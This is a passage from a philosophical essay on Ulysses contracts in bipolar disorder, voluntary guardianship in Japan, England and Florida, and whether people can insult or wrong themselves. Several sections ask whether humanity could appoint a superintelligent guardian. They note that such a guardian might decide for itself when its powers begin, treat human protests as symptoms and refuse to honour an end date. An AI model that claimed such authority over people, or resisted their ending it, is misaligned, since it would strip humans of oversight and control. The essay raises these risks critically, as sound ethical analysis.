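If Marit has lost the capacity to decide about treatment, following her directive is not very controversial. Her present refusal is like that of Carl, the confused patient in Groll's example, and her own instructions are surely a better guide than a stranger's guess about what is good for her. But *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that doctors are usually supposed to enforce these contracts earlier, when the patient is most likely still legally competent.

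The reason is timing. One Dutch patient said that she never becomes dangerous enough for ordinary compulsory admission, so without a directive nobody could intervene. In the first week, when treatment would help most, Marit may fully understand her illness and the medication and still prefer to stay high. By the time she is plainly incompetent, the money may be gone.

Critics have objected to such contracts since at least the early 1980s, when the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser published *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists*. Van Melle and colleagues list the main charges in this literature: self-paternalism, pressure on the patient while she drafts the contract, premature use, and consent that has expired or leaves no room for a change of mind. Expired consent is the most serious charge when the patient is competent. A woman who agreed on Monday to an operation on Friday can refuse it on Friday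 morning, and no surgeon would hold her to the form she signed. It is not obvious why a psychiatrist should be able to hold a competent patient to her earlier consent.

Defenders answer that respect for autonomy covers a person's control over her life as well as her wishes at a given moment. The philosopher John Davis argued that enforcing the contract lets a patient shape her circumstances over time, and that she will live with the consequences long after the episode. If nobody may hold Marit to her word, she can't make the one arrangement she thinks would protect her job.

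Both sides appeal to autonomy, so that appeal can't settle the dispute. Later instructions usually override earlier ones, so we need a reason why Marit's earlier instruction should prevail. One possible reason is that she foresaw this refusal and told her doctors to disregard it. The surgical patient did not predict her change of mind, so it may reflect something she has learned since Monday. But when Marit says "I feel wonderful and I don't need the tablets", her doctors learn only what she already told them in the spring.

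This answer covers only the refusals Marit foresaw. If she refuses because she is pregnant, or because a new drug has made her ill, her directive did not deal with that reason. Helen can ignore "I'm dying for a cigarette", but she should probably listen if Nora says that her mother has died and she can't face quitting this month. A contract that required helpers to ignore all reasons would leave the person in as bad a position as Odysseus shouting about the rock.

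Another defence accepts that the doctors act paternalistically and relies on the consent Marit will give when she recovers. A small body of research on patients' views after involuntary treatment found that a substantial proportion thought it had been justified, although many did not. Like Nora's thanks in June, Marit's later consent would not remove an insult. The defence also fails when nobody expects a recovery. Someone with advancing dementia will never look back and approve, so if the override depends on later consent, her present wishes should prevail over what she once wrote.

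### Whether a later self is somebody else

One way out of the conflict is to deny that both instructions come from the same person in the sense that matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that concern for our own future should depend roughly on the degree to which our later psychology is connected with our present one. In 2023 the medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson applied this idea to patients, in a view now known as identity-relative paternalism. According to *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, the view rests on the thought that it could be wrong to let people do to their future selves what it would be wrong for them to do to others.

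That paper uses the thought against Cholbi, who ranks interferences by which rational power they affect and thinks it hardest to justify tampering with a person's power to recognize things as worth choosing. The paper takes up his case of a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her grown child from drinking. Fifty years on, the child might have a failing liver, depression and little in common with the young person who started drinking. If we would stop someone from doing such harm to a neighbour, the paper argues, the mother may do no wrong by making sure her child never sees drink as worth choosing.

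The argument would let doctors treat Marit while she is manic to protect the woman who will find her account empty a month later. But it doesn't depend on her directive, and would apply equally if she had signed nothing or had signed a refusal. It also isn't confined to illness, since smokers and people who save nothing for old age harm their later selves too. A superintelligent guardian could use it to override almost any long-term choice and claim to be protecting someone else, in which case the ward could not even complain of paternalism.

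If manic Marit were a different person, the directive would also be hard to justify, because well Marit would have ordered doctors to medicate a stranger. Many patients defend directives by saying that they turn into someone else when they are ill, but taken literally, that claim is a reason against directives. The claim probably isn't literally true of an episode that lasts a few weeks, after which the patient regains her old values and remembers at least some of what she did. Parfit's argument is stronger for changes over fifty years than for changes over a month.

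One reply to Wilkinson is that a person owns her successive selves, and that shaping them is part of having a life of her own. The paper on Cholbi answers that the chooser is always the person at some particular time, so it is unclear which self is the owner. Another reply is that even if Marit's later self counts as someone else, Marit is deciding on that person's behalf, as a relative might decide for an unconscious patient. A relative who decides badly isn't attacking the patient, and the remedy is to ask what the patient herself would want. Marit's directive would be about the best evidence of what her later self would want.

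### What people with bipolar disorder think

Philosophers wrote about Ulysses contracts for decades before anyone surveyed a large number of the people who might sign one. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in autumn 2017. The sample was 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 719 (77 per cent) thought a self-binding statement was definitely or probably a good idea, 13 per cent were neutral and 10 per cent were against.

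The researchers then studied the written reasons of 565 respondents, 82 per cent of whom were in favour. Of the 565, 62 per cent had been in hospital for psychiatric care at least once, and about a third had been detained. Detention was somewhat more common among those in favour (36 per cent) than among those against (25 per cent), so people who had been detained did not, as a group, reject the idea.

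People usually justify directives by the harm they prevent, but only 13 per cent of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as reducing risk, while 89 per cent wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell." Another, who has given staff permission to detain them if necessary, said, "It gives back the power to me."

Among the 65 who rejected directives, 40 per cent argued that their thinking in a crisis is still valid. One enjoyed mania, got a lot done during it, and did not regard it as destructive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment. The same share raised objections of principle, such as human rights and the loss of self-respect. "Not empowering or respectful," one wrote. About half had practical worries, for example that a directive would go out of date.

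Only 5.6 per cent of the mailing list completed the questionnaire, even counting carers, and people already interested in advance planning were probably more likely to respond. The respondents who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It asked whether staff should respect a care plan that the person no longer agrees with during an episode, but it didn't mention force, so some people who ticked "definitely yes" may not have been picturing a forced injection.

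The survey gives little support to overriding competent refusals, either. Gergel and colleagues found that most respondents, for and against, seemed to assume that a directive would apply only once the person had lost the capacity to decide. Only twelve of the 565 worried about ensuring this. This confidence may be justified for severe mania, but the experience of the Dutch patients who couldn't tell excitement from early mania suggests that the boundary is less clear to the person going through it.

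Later work has also been favourable. A German, British and Dutch team concluded that the benefits of directives clearly outweigh the risks (Ruhr University Bochum 2023). Van Melle and colleagues found that none of the fundamental ethical objections came up in their Dutch interviews, and suggest that these objections do not apply in practice. The interviews don't justify that inference. As the researchers point out, everyone in the study had a directive or had worked with them, and people who find directives degrading presumably don't write them.

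### Who makes the judgment

A doctor who medicates Marit against her will acts on a low opinion of her judgment. If she has written a directive, that opinion is her own rather than the doctor's, based on episodes that she remembers and the doctor may never have seen. She also limited it to certain weeks and symptoms, so it doesn't imply the wholesale inferiority that makes Cornell object to pervasive care, or anything about how she votes, works or brings up her children.

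This seems to matter to at least some patients. One of the Dutch interviewees contrasted having a plan of one's own with having an institution impose a measure because of one's "limited insight". The treatment might be the same either way, but with the plan, the patient said, "I felt less small." This is one remark by one satisfied person, but it is close to what the insult account predicts, since the two situations differ mainly in whose judgment the staff act on.

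Some harsh language in the survey supports the same point. Supporters called themselves irrational when ill, and one asked whether lunatics should run the asylum. Gergel and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have exaggerated on purpose to distance themselves from their ill selves. Such remarks would insult a patient if anyone else made them to her, but they can be part of how she copes when she makes them about a condition she has come through.

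However, a directive doesn't guarantee that a patient will be respected. One Dutch patient had written down a drug he wanted in a crisis, but staff did not give it to him, most likely because it isn't a treatment for psychosis. He told the interviewer that he no longer expected psychiatrists to follow what he had written. They had asked for his instructions and then treated them as suggestions, which may well be worse than never asking.

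Even when a directive doesn't insult the person who writes it, the law around it can. Gloeckler and colleagues point out that in the Netherlands a person must have her capacity assessed before she writes a psychiatric directive, but not before she writes one about cancer or a stroke. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes much further and holds that denying people legal capacity because of impaired decision-making is inherently discriminatory. Gergel and colleagues reply that many patients want others to recognize their impairment, so that their advance decisions can take effect. Both points can be right, because a rule may serve the patients who want it and still single out psychiatric patients as people who must prove their competence.

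### What a whole people could copy

A people can bind itself in advance, as constitutions show, and much of Marit's directive would carry over to a contract with a guardian. Suppose the nuclear powers agreed that a superintelligence should block all launches for seventy-two hours whenever a warning system reports an attack, whatever their leaders order in the meantime. The lapse in judgment is foreseeable, because leaders with twenty minutes to decide may panic. The trigger is a particular event, and the guardian's only job is to block launches until a fixed time.

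Such a contract would hardly demean anyone. It implies that people make bad decisions in twenty minutes on poor information, which most of us would admit about ourselves. But like the sailors with wax in their ears, the guardian might ignore a genuine warning, so the drafters would have to decide, while calm, what it should listen to.

Humanity would find other features of Marit's situation much harder to reproduce. She has been ill before. One Dutch patient said she learned more with each episode and could then put more into her directive. Humanity has made many bad decisions but has never recovered from them in the care of a superintelligence, so it would be drafting its directive largely from prediction.

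Marit's directive also depends on people who stay well while she is ill. A judge and an independent psychiatrist, who neither wrote the directive nor will provide the care, check whether the trigger has occurred. If the condition affects all of humanity, every human judge may have it. The guardian would then be the only party without it, and would decide for itself when its powers begin and whether our protests are symptoms. Humans could keep control of the trigger, as the nuclear powers do if they build the warning system themselves, but this works only for conditions that people can recognize while they are in them.

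Humanity would also have less assurance of release than Odysseus or Marit. Odysseus's crew had no reason to keep him tied up after the island, and a Dutch hospital that held Marit beyond her directive would have to answer to a court. No court would have power over a superintelligent guardian. Unless the contract gave people a way to end the arrangement that the guardian could not block, they would depend on the guardian to honour the end date. The contract might also bind people who never signed it, a problem that doesn't arise in Marit's case.

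The biggest difference may be the reason for asking. Marit says that she judges badly when she is manic. Someone who wants a guardian because humans are short-sighted, quarrelsome and slow to learn is describing our normal condition. There are no episodes, so the contract can't specify a trigger or a point of recovery, and we have no well self whose instructions the guardian could follow against those of a sick one. Asking for a guardian on these grounds is the same kind of request as a healthy adult makes when she signs over her affairs permanently.

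## Voluntary guardianship: handing over one's affairs without a fixed end

Some legal systems let an adult arrange for someone else to run her affairs for the rest of her life. Under Japan's voluntary guardianship, for example, she chooses her guardian while she is well, and the arrangement normally lasts until she dies. It covers much more than Marit's directive, which dealt with certain symptoms and a limited hospital stay. In one document, she can hand over the management of her savings, flat, medical arrangements and care home contract.

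Suppose Michiko, who is seventy-six and lives alone in Osaka, wants her niece Yumi to take over when she can no longer manage.

### From the notary to the family court

The rules come from Japan's *Act on the Voluntary Guardianship Contract* (1999), available in English on the government's Japanese Law Translation site. Michiko and Yumi must make their contract before a notary. It can cover all or part of Michiko's daily life, medical care and property. Once the contract is on the official register, Yumi still has no powers as a guardian, and she may have none for fifteen years.

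Japan's Ministry of Justice (2026), in *任意後見制度の利用促進*, a paper on promoting voluntary guardianship, reports what notaries told it about the contracts they drew up in May and June 2025. More than 80 per cent of the wards were seventy or older. Only about a quarter of the wards commissioned the deed themselves, while lawyers and other professionals did so in nearly 40 per cent of cases. An elderly woman may well ask her lawyer to book the appointment, so these figures don't show that anyone was pushed into a contract. But they make the notary's interview more important, because it may be the first time a stranger asks the ward whether she wants a guardian. The notaries met the ward in person in about 95 per cent of cases. In most of the others they relied on what her representatives or relatives told them.

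Once Michiko's capacity to understand her own situation becomes inadequate, she, Yumi, a spouse or a fairly close relative can ask the family court to appoint a supervisor. Yumi's authority begins only when the court does so. If anyone other than Michiko asks, Michiko has to consent, unless she can no longer express her wishes. The court will not appoint one if Yumi has sued her aunt or has a record of serious misconduct.

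The supervisor can't be Yumi's spouse, parent, child or sibling. The supervisor reports regularly to the court, can demand accounts from Yumi at any time, and can look into Michiko's finances. If Yumi wants to buy her aunt's flat, the supervisor acts for Michiko in the sale.

Yumi must respect Michiko's intent and take account of her health and circumstances. The contract gives Yumi power to act for Michiko but takes none away from Michiko, who can still sign things for herself. A full guardian whom a Japanese court appoints without such a contract can cancel almost anything the ward does beyond everyday matters.

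Before the guardianship becomes active, either woman can cancel it at any time, without a reason, by using a notarized document. Afterwards, either needs legitimate grounds and the family court's permission. This protects Michiko, because Yumi can't simply walk out on someone who depends on her. But Michiko can't leave just because she has had enough of Yumi, either. She can ask the court to dismiss Yumi, but only for misconduct or unfitness. Marit faced a similar obstacle while she was manic, but her episode would pass, and Michiko's dementia probably won't.

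### Contracts that nobody activates

People in Japan made about 17,000 of these contracts in 2024, up from about 10,000 in 2015, but very few are active. Japan's Supreme Court (2026) counts 2,833 people under active voluntary guardianship at the end of 2025 in its yearly overview of guardianship cases, *成年後見関係事件の概況*. That is about one in ninety of the 259,901 people under adult guardianship of any kind. During 2025 the family courts received 881 petitions to appoint a supervisor for a voluntary guardian and granted 731.

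Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. In 2021 and 2022 the ministry wrote to about 180,000 wards and prospective guardians whose contracts had no supervisor. Of the 25,669 who replied, 85 per cent had not asked for a supervisor. The most common reason, which 68 per cent of that group gave, was that the ward's judgment was still fine.

More worryingly, about 17 per cent of those who hadn't asked said that an ordinary agency contract was serving them well enough. Such a contract takes effect immediately, and notaries reported that 58 per cent of the guardianship contracts they drew up in 2025 came with one. So Yumi might pay her aunt's bills from the first day and carry on after her aunt can no longer check them. No supervisor will be appointed unless somebody goes to the court.

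The ministry also asked those who hadn't petitioned what they would do if the ward's judgment declined. About 47 per cent said they would definitely or probably petition, while 31 per cent said they wouldn't, probably wouldn't or didn't know. Nearly half of those who gave a reason for holding back were content with the agency contract, and about a quarter disliked the idea of supervision.

The figures need caution because only about 14 per cent of the people the ministry wrote to replied, and because it pooled the answers of wards and prospective guardians, whose interests differ most over supervision. Asked why wards had signed, 63 per cent of respondents cited the contract's public safeguards and 39 per cent cited being able to choose the guardian. Supervision therefore seems to be a large part of what people want when they sign, although some of them, or their guardians, later avoid it.

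Japan's parliament passed a reform of the law on 17 June 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Enacts Bill Overhauling Guardianship System*, and the changes must take effect by December 2028. Under the ministry's bill text, a ward will be able to use a notarial deed to name someone, such as a neighbour, who may ask the court to start the guardianship, which makes the contract less likely to be forgotten. The guardian will have to give the ward information, listen to her and find out what she wants, as well as respect her wishes. Either party will be able to cancel part of the contract and keep the rest, but cancelling after activation will still require the court's permission.

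The reform also loosens supervision. The court will normally appoint a supervisor, but it may supervise the guardian itself if it finds a supervisor plainly unnecessary. The ministry's example is a lawyer who knows the system well, has already worked for the ward and does not expect to have dealings with her on his own behalf. This would bring voluntary guardianship closer to the court-ordered kind, in which courts appointed a separate supervisor in only 3.4 per cent of new cases in 2025.

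Professionals are not always honest, though. According to the Supreme Court's count of misconduct by guardians (*後見人等による不正事例*), courts finished dealing with 26 cases involving professionals in 2025, with losses of about 160 million yen. That is few compared with the more than 35,000 guardians from outside the ward's family whom courts appointed in that year alone. But the count leaves out undiscovered thefts, and discovering them is part of a supervisor's job.

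### England and Florida

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 provides for the lasting power of attorney, which is far more common there than voluntary guardianship is in Japan. A person appoints an attorney, whose role corresponds to the guardian's. Someone independent certifies that she understands the document and is not being pressured to sign it, and a public office registers it. One kind of power covers property and another covers health and welfare. An attorney for property can start at once if the person agrees, but an attorney for health and welfare can make only the decisions that she has become unable to make. No court has to activate either kind, and nobody routinely supervises the attorney. However, the public office investigates complaints, and a court can remove an attorney who abuses the role.

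Under Florida Statutes' *Voluntary guardianship* (2025), the court must appoint a guardian for a mentally competent adult who asks for one and can't manage her property because of age or physical infirmity. The guardianship can cover all her property or only the part she specifies. A doctor must certify that she understands what she is delegating, and the guardian must file a new certificate with each annual report, based on an examination in the previous ninety days. She can end the guardianship by filing a notice with the court.

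| | Japan | England and Wales | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ward can hand over | Daily life, care and property, in whole or part | Property, or health and welfare, by separate powers | Property, in whole or part |
| When the guardian can start | When the ward's capacity is inadequate and the court has appointed a supervisor | Property: at once, if she agrees. Health: when she can't make the decision | When the court grants the competent ward's request |
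| Who checks the guardian | A supervisor, who reports to the court | Nobody routinely; officials investigate complaints | The court, through annual reports |
| How the ward can leave | Freely before activation; afterwards only with the court's permission | By revoking the power while she has capacity | By filing a notice |

None of these systems lets a healthy adult give up control for life and lose the right to take it back. Japan's contract takes effect only when the ward's judgment fails. An English attorney can act for a healthy woman, but she can dismiss him at any time. Florida does appoint guardians for competent people, but only when age or physical infirmity prevents them from managing their affairs. Nora, who is fit but struggles to quit smoking, wouldn't qualify, and neither would someone whose only reason was that other people have better judgment.

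In most guardianships the ward's incapacity justifies the guardian's power, but Florida's yearly certificate requires a voluntary guardian to keep showing that the ward is competent. This makes sense if the guardian's authority depends on the ward's continuing request, since only someone who understands the arrangement can keep requesting it.

### The objection from equal standing

The strongest legal challenge to guardianship comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. The convention's committee interpreted the article in its first General Comment in 2014. It distinguished legal capacity, the standing to hold and exercise rights, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions. The committee objects to denying people legal capacity because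 their decision-making is impaired.

The committee therefore wants states to replace substituted decision-making with support for people's own decisions. It says the systems it opposes remove a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; allow someone else to appoint the decision-maker, even against her will; and base decisions on what others think is objectively in her best interests instead of on her will and preferences. Even a kind and sensible guardian can be part of such a system. The harm lies in the ward's lower standing, so the committee's complaint resembles the insult account.

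The natural reply is that a chosen guardian carries out the ward's will. Suppose Michiko's contract directs Yumi to sell the flat when the stairs become too much and to find a care home near the river. When Yumi does this, she carries out a decision Michiko made years earlier. Yumi need not believe she knows better than her aunt, and probably doesn't.

The reply answers much of the objection to Japan's voluntary kind. Michiko chose Yumi herself and keeps her legal capacity, and Yumi has to respect her intent. English law does less well on the third of these, because an attorney must act in the person's best interests. The Act requires the attorney to consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values when working out what those interests are, but they don't settle the question. In Groll's terms, the person's will might then be at most substantially decisive.

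But the committee would still object to how Michiko's guardianship begins and ends. In its General Comment, it treats advance planning as an important form of support, but it says that the person herself should decide when her plan takes effect, and that this should not depend on an assessment that she lacks mental capacity. It also says she should be free to end a support arrangement at any time. In Japan, the contract takes effect on the basis of such an assessment, and she then needs a court's permission to end it.

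These two rules matter most if Michiko changes her mind. Suppose the time comes to sell the flat and she begs to stay. "Carrying out her will" could then mean following the contract or following what she says today. If she still understands what staying would involve, there seems little reason to put her old instruction first, since her contract, unlike Marit's directive, contains no instruction to ignore a later refusal. If she thinks her late husband is coming home for dinner, Yumi has better reason to follow the contract. Her distress should still count for a good deal, and the reformed law will require Yumi to listen to her.

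The committee's position is hard to apply to people who can't communicate at all. For them, the committee would replace best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences", but somebody still has to do the interpreting and sign the papers. A niece whom the person chose, and who has known her for forty years, seems a good candidate. Not all governments have accepted the committee's reading of the convention. When Australia and Canada ratified it, both declared that they understood it to permit substituted decision-making in some circumstances.

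Japan's reform makes court-ordered guardianship somewhat more like voluntary guardianship. The Ministry of Justice's *民法等の一部を改正する法律* (2026), a summary of the new law, describes a single system of assistance that will replace the two strongest forms of guardianship. As a rule, the court will grant an assistant powers over particular acts, and only with the person's consent. The person will also be able to leave the system when she no longer needs help, even if her judgment has not recovered. Today, she cannot leave unless it recovers.

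### What makes a chosen guardian less demeaning

There is little evidence of how wards feel. The ministry's questionnaire covered cost, convenience and reasons for signing, but not whether wards felt looked down on. The Dutch patient who "felt less small" with a plan of his own had a psychiatric directive, so his remark is only weak evidence about guardianship for life. The argument that voluntary guardianship is less demeaning therefore rests mainly on its terms.

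Michiko's choice of Yumi matters because the guardianship then doesn't start from someone else's low opinion of her. Japanese law gives the choice weight, since a court can currently override a registered contract by imposing its own guardianship only when her interests especially require it. But the choice covers little beyond who will decide and about what. As with Nora's request that Helen manage everything, each later decision could still rest on the guardian's claim to know better.

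The duty to follow Michiko's wishes limits that claim. Yumi has to decide whether her aunt would want to sell, rather than whether selling is wise. She can be an expert on what her aunt would want without thinking herself wiser than her aunt, just as anyone may know which film a friend would enjoy.

The supervisor makes a different contribution, which is easy to overlook because the supervisor may never talk to Michiko about how she feels. If the law checked only Michiko's competence, it would imply that she was the only person who might go wrong. Requiring Yumi to produce accounts treats Yumi as fallible too. The supervisor can also act for Michiko when she can no longer notice that money is missing. England manages without routine supervision, and most attorneys are presumably honest, but a person who has lost capacity may be unable to make the complaint that would start an investigation.

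Being able to leave matters most while the ward is competent. As long as she can end the guardianship by saying so, her will still decides whether she has a guardian at all, even if she has left every other decision to someone else. Once she can no longer understand what leaving would mean, the freedom to leave protects her less, and may even expose her to a relative who wants her to sign a cancellation. She then has to rely more on the supervisor and the duty to follow her wishes. Japan's restriction on leaving is defensible for such a ward, but much less so for one in the early stages of dementia who can't stand her guardian any more.

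If humanity asked for a superintelligent guardian, most of the people under it would be competent adults, closer to a ward in Florida than to Michiko after activation. The reason for restricting Michiko's exit would not apply to them. A charter that let them leave only with somebody's permission would treat them as if they had already lost the capacity to decide, even if they had voted for the charter and could find someone to supervise a superintelligence.

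## Whether anyone can insult themselves

Suppose Nora signs all her affairs over to Helen, and a neighbour tells her that she has insulted herself. Nora might answer that nobody can do that, because an insult needs one person to give it and another to receive it. If she is right, humanity can't demean itself by asking for a guardian either, and the only complaints left would be against the guardian or from people who never agreed. Philosophers have defended versions of Nora's answer since Aristotle, although most were writing about injustice rather than insult.

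### Why it might be impossible

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that no one can willingly suffer injustice. His example is Glaucus, who in the *Iliad* gives Diomedes gold armour in exchange for bronze. Glaucus lost by the exchange, but the armour was his to give, so nobody treated him unjustly. People can choose to be harmed, but they suffer injustice only when the act goes against their wishes. Aristotle therefore holds that a man who kills himself in anger wrongs the city, not himself.

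Aristotle also argues that injustice takes two people, because one ends up with too much and the other with too little. A man who robbed himself would gain and lose the same thing at the same time. Similarly, if an insult sets one person above another, Nora would have to stand both above and below herself to insult herself.

Thomas Hobbes applies the idea to politics in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that when subjects set up a sovereign, each subject is the author of everything the sovereign does. A subject who complains of injury is therefore complaining about his own act. He can't accuse the sovereign of injury, or even himself, because "to do injury to ones selfe, is impossible". By injury Hobbes means injustice, and he accepts that a sovereign can act wickedly. In chapter 21, he says that when King David had Uriah killed, he wronged God but not Uriah, who had given David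 the right to do as he pleased. A superintelligent guardian authorized by humanity could give the same answer to any ward who complained.

The American philosopher Marcus Singer gave the modern version of the argument in a 1959 article, *On Duties to Oneself*. If Nora has a duty to someone, that person has a right against her, and anyone who holds a right can give it up. So if Nora owes Helen forty pounds, Helen can cancel the debt. If Nora owed the money to herself, she could cancel the debt whenever paying became inconvenient, and a duty she could cancel at will would not bind her. Likewise, a duty not to insult herself would lapse as soon as she decided to insult herself.

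### Rights that we usually waive

One reply to Singer is that we can't release ourselves from some duties. Kant thought that we owe it to ourselves, as beings who can choose our own goals, to stay alive, develop some of our talents and avoid servility. These duties protect the capacity to choose, so a person can't use that capacity to opt out of them. A Kantian can add that a patient who consents to surgery releases the surgeon from a duty, and that her power to do this seems to rest on a moral standing she can't give up.

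Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why we admire people who sacrifice themselves. If everyone had an unwaivable right not to be harmed by herself, a woman who gave a kidney to a stranger would be doing wrong. Kantians say that duties to oneself protect a person's agency, not her welfare. This helps explain why she may donate a kidney, but less clearly why someone may give up her life.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt defend a bolder reply in *Wronging Oneself*. They think we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against everyone else, and that we can waive them. Singer's premise is then true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a duty can bind you until someone releases you from it. A promise to an easygoing friend is binding even though the friend will let you off as soon as you ask.

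On this view, a person has a right against herself that she not pinch her own arm or pour hot coffee into her mouth. She waives the right when she decides to do either, so she doesn't violate it. To show that the self is a special case, a critic would need two situations that differ only in whether the victim is oneself or someone else. Pinching a stranger without warning differs from pinching oneself in a second way, because the stranger is unwilling. If the stranger agrees to the pinch, the moral difference disappears.

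Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt hold that a valid decision waives a waivable right when the person who holds the right and the person who would otherwise infringe it make that decision together. They don't rely on consent in the ordinary sense, since nobody says "go ahead" to herself before drinking coffee. Two dancers who know each other well can decide together without asking permission before every turn. When someone acts alone on herself, she is both the holder of the right and the person who would infringe it, so everyone concerned has taken part in the decision.

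The interesting cases are where the waiver fails. It can fail through carelessness, as when a woman who ought to know about her lavender allergy turns on a lavender diffuser and makes herself ill. It can fail because someone doesn't know she is entitled to refuse, which is how Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt interpret Thomas Hill's example of servility, a wife who defers to her husband in everything. And some rights may sometimes be unwaivable. If a healthy man offers his heart to cure a stranger's mild arrhythmia, Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think the surgeon who accepts is a murderer and the donor wrongs himself.

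Not everyone will share that last intuition, but the view doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks that people may give their lives away for any reason can hold that the donor can waive the right against both the surgeon and himself. The argument also doesn't refute the view that morality concerns only other people, and Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt say they aren't trying to persuade readers who hold it. But it does show that the idea of a right against oneself is coherent and needs no principles beyond those we already apply to other people.

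Aristotle's first argument is partly right, since a willing victim is usually not wronged. But Aristotle saw that people who lack self-control pose a problem for it. He says such a person acts against his own wish, because no one wishes for what he doesn't think good. When Nora lights a cigarette she thinks she shouldn't smoke, she seems to harm herself against her own wishes. To deny that she wrongs herself, Aristotle has to fall back on his claim that injustice requires more than one person.

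Hobbes loses more if people can wrong themselves, because David could then have wronged Uriah even though David's act was also Uriah's. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue that, other things being equal, a person can lend others the same authority she has over herself. Nora can authorize Helen to sell her lease if she may sell it herself, but if Nora's own decision to sell would be invalid, authorizing Helen doesn't make it valid. A guardian could therefore cite humanity's authorization only where the decision was competent, informed and voluntary, and concerned something people can give up. Rousseau thought that a people who gave themselves away for nothing would not be competent, because they would have to be mad.

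### Whether an insult needs someone to resent it

None of this yet shows that people can insult themselves, because some wrongs can't be done to oneself. As Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt point out, nobody can steal her own property, push in front of herself in a queue or override her own will. These acts are impossible because they need two people with different places in the queue or different wishes, not because morality treats the self more leniently.

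Paternalism, as Shiffrin and Cornell define it, seems, like queue-jumping, to be something nobody can do to herself, since nobody can judge better than she herself does at the same moment. Quong's conditions involve no such comparison, so Nora can meet them if she tries to help herself by signing her affairs away because she thinks she can't run her own life.

It seems that a person can be insulted without feeling insulted, though this is less clear than that he can break a leg while unconscious. If a doctor makes fun of a man's body while he is under anaesthetic, most of us would say that the doctor insulted him even if he never hears of it, and would expect him to be angry if he found out. A servant who has learned from childhood that servants are worthless may feel nothing when his employer calls him a dog, but his employer has still insulted him. These cases suggest that an insult entitles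 a person to feel resentment but doesn't depend on his feeling it.

A further problem with self-insult is that if anyone sincerely insults herself, usually nobody present will object. A golfer who calls himself an idiot after missing a short putt is annoyed because he expects better of himself, so he is not insulting himself in any serious way. But someone who sincerely thinks she is worth less than other people will not resent hearing it from herself.

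We can still call it an insult if people have a standing that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them, because then a person can be mistaken about her own standing. Hobbes would deny that people have such a standing. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan*, he says that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his power. The contempt he forbids in chapter 15 is contempt for another. Someone who holds this view can say that Nora has underpriced herself, but not that she has failed to give herself her due.

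People can also agree to insults. A comedian who invites her friends to mock her on her birthday has no complaint when they do. If deciding to act waives one's rights against oneself, then self-mockery wrongs nobody either, so long as the decision is valid. But some demeaning wrongs may not violate a right. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt mention Cornell's suggestion that a person may wrong someone merely by having demeaning thoughts about her, without infringing any right. If that is possible, there may be no right for the decision to waive. They leave this dispute aside, so their account of rights doesn't settle whether self-insult is wrong.

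### Three readings

The charge that someone has insulted herself makes sense in at least three ways, and each needs different evidence.

Saying that a person insults herself can mean that her act shows contempt for herself. Suppose Nora signs the form because she thinks a person like her doesn't deserve a say in anything. Her neighbour Joan signs an identical form because she is going to sea for a year. Only Nora insults herself in this sense, and you couldn't tell that from the forms.

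Insulting oneself can also mean doing something whose public meaning lowers other people of the same kind. Suppose Nora is the only woman in a furniture restorers' association, and she tells its newsletter that she has given her accounts to a man because women are hopeless with money. Even if she meant it as a joke, other women can resent the remark, and it applies to her too because she is a woman. This reading answers Aristotle's point that a wrong takes two people, since most of the people Nora insults are other women.

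On the remaining reading, the act slights a later self. Derek Parfit's example is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. So he signs a document giving the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he begs her. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt cite him as someone who seems to wrong himself by forcing his future self to act on his present preferences.

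The nobleman gives his later self much less credit than Marit gives hers, since she expects to recover and agree with her directive again. He expects to become a middle-aged landowner with ordinary mental powers and different opinions, and he dismisses those opinions in advance as corruption. The older man can hear this and resent it even if he is the same person, since people quite commonly hold grudges against their younger selves.

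Whether the first reading applies to a guardian depends on why people asked for it, and whether the second applies depends on what the request implies about human beings in general. The third would apply mainly to a grant of authority that people could not take back.

### Cases in which consent did not settle the matter

Courts have sometimes had to decide whether a person's dignity can be a reason to stop him from doing something he is willing to do. The best-known example comes from France. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, began to appear in dwarf-throwing shows in discotheques in July 1991. He wore protective gear, and customers threw him a short distance onto an air bed.

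In October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned one of these shows, and the mayor of Aix-en-Provence banned another the following January. Wackenheim and the promoter, Fun Production, sued and won in both local administrative courts. The towns appealed, and France's highest administrative court restored the bans. According to the Conseil d'Etat's *Commune de Morsang-sur-Orge* (1995), the show undermined human dignity "by its very object", because spectators used a disabled man, presented as such, as a missile. A mayor could ban it even though Wackenheim took part willingly, for pay and with safety equipment. According to the programme for a conference on the ruling's thirtieth anniversary, held by the town of Morsang-sur-Orge (2025), the judges were the first to make respect for human dignity a part of public order.

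The court gave only brief reasons. Patrick Frydman, the member of the court whose job was to give an independent opinion on the case, made the fuller argument. Frydman (1995), in *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, describes customers, more or less drunk, picking Wackenheim up by a handle like a suitcase. He rejected a comparison with a circus's human cannonball because the promoter's advertising used Wackenheim's disability to attract customers. He thought Wackenheim's consent was legally irrelevant, just as a victim's submission does not excuse an assault, and that the wages made matters worse.

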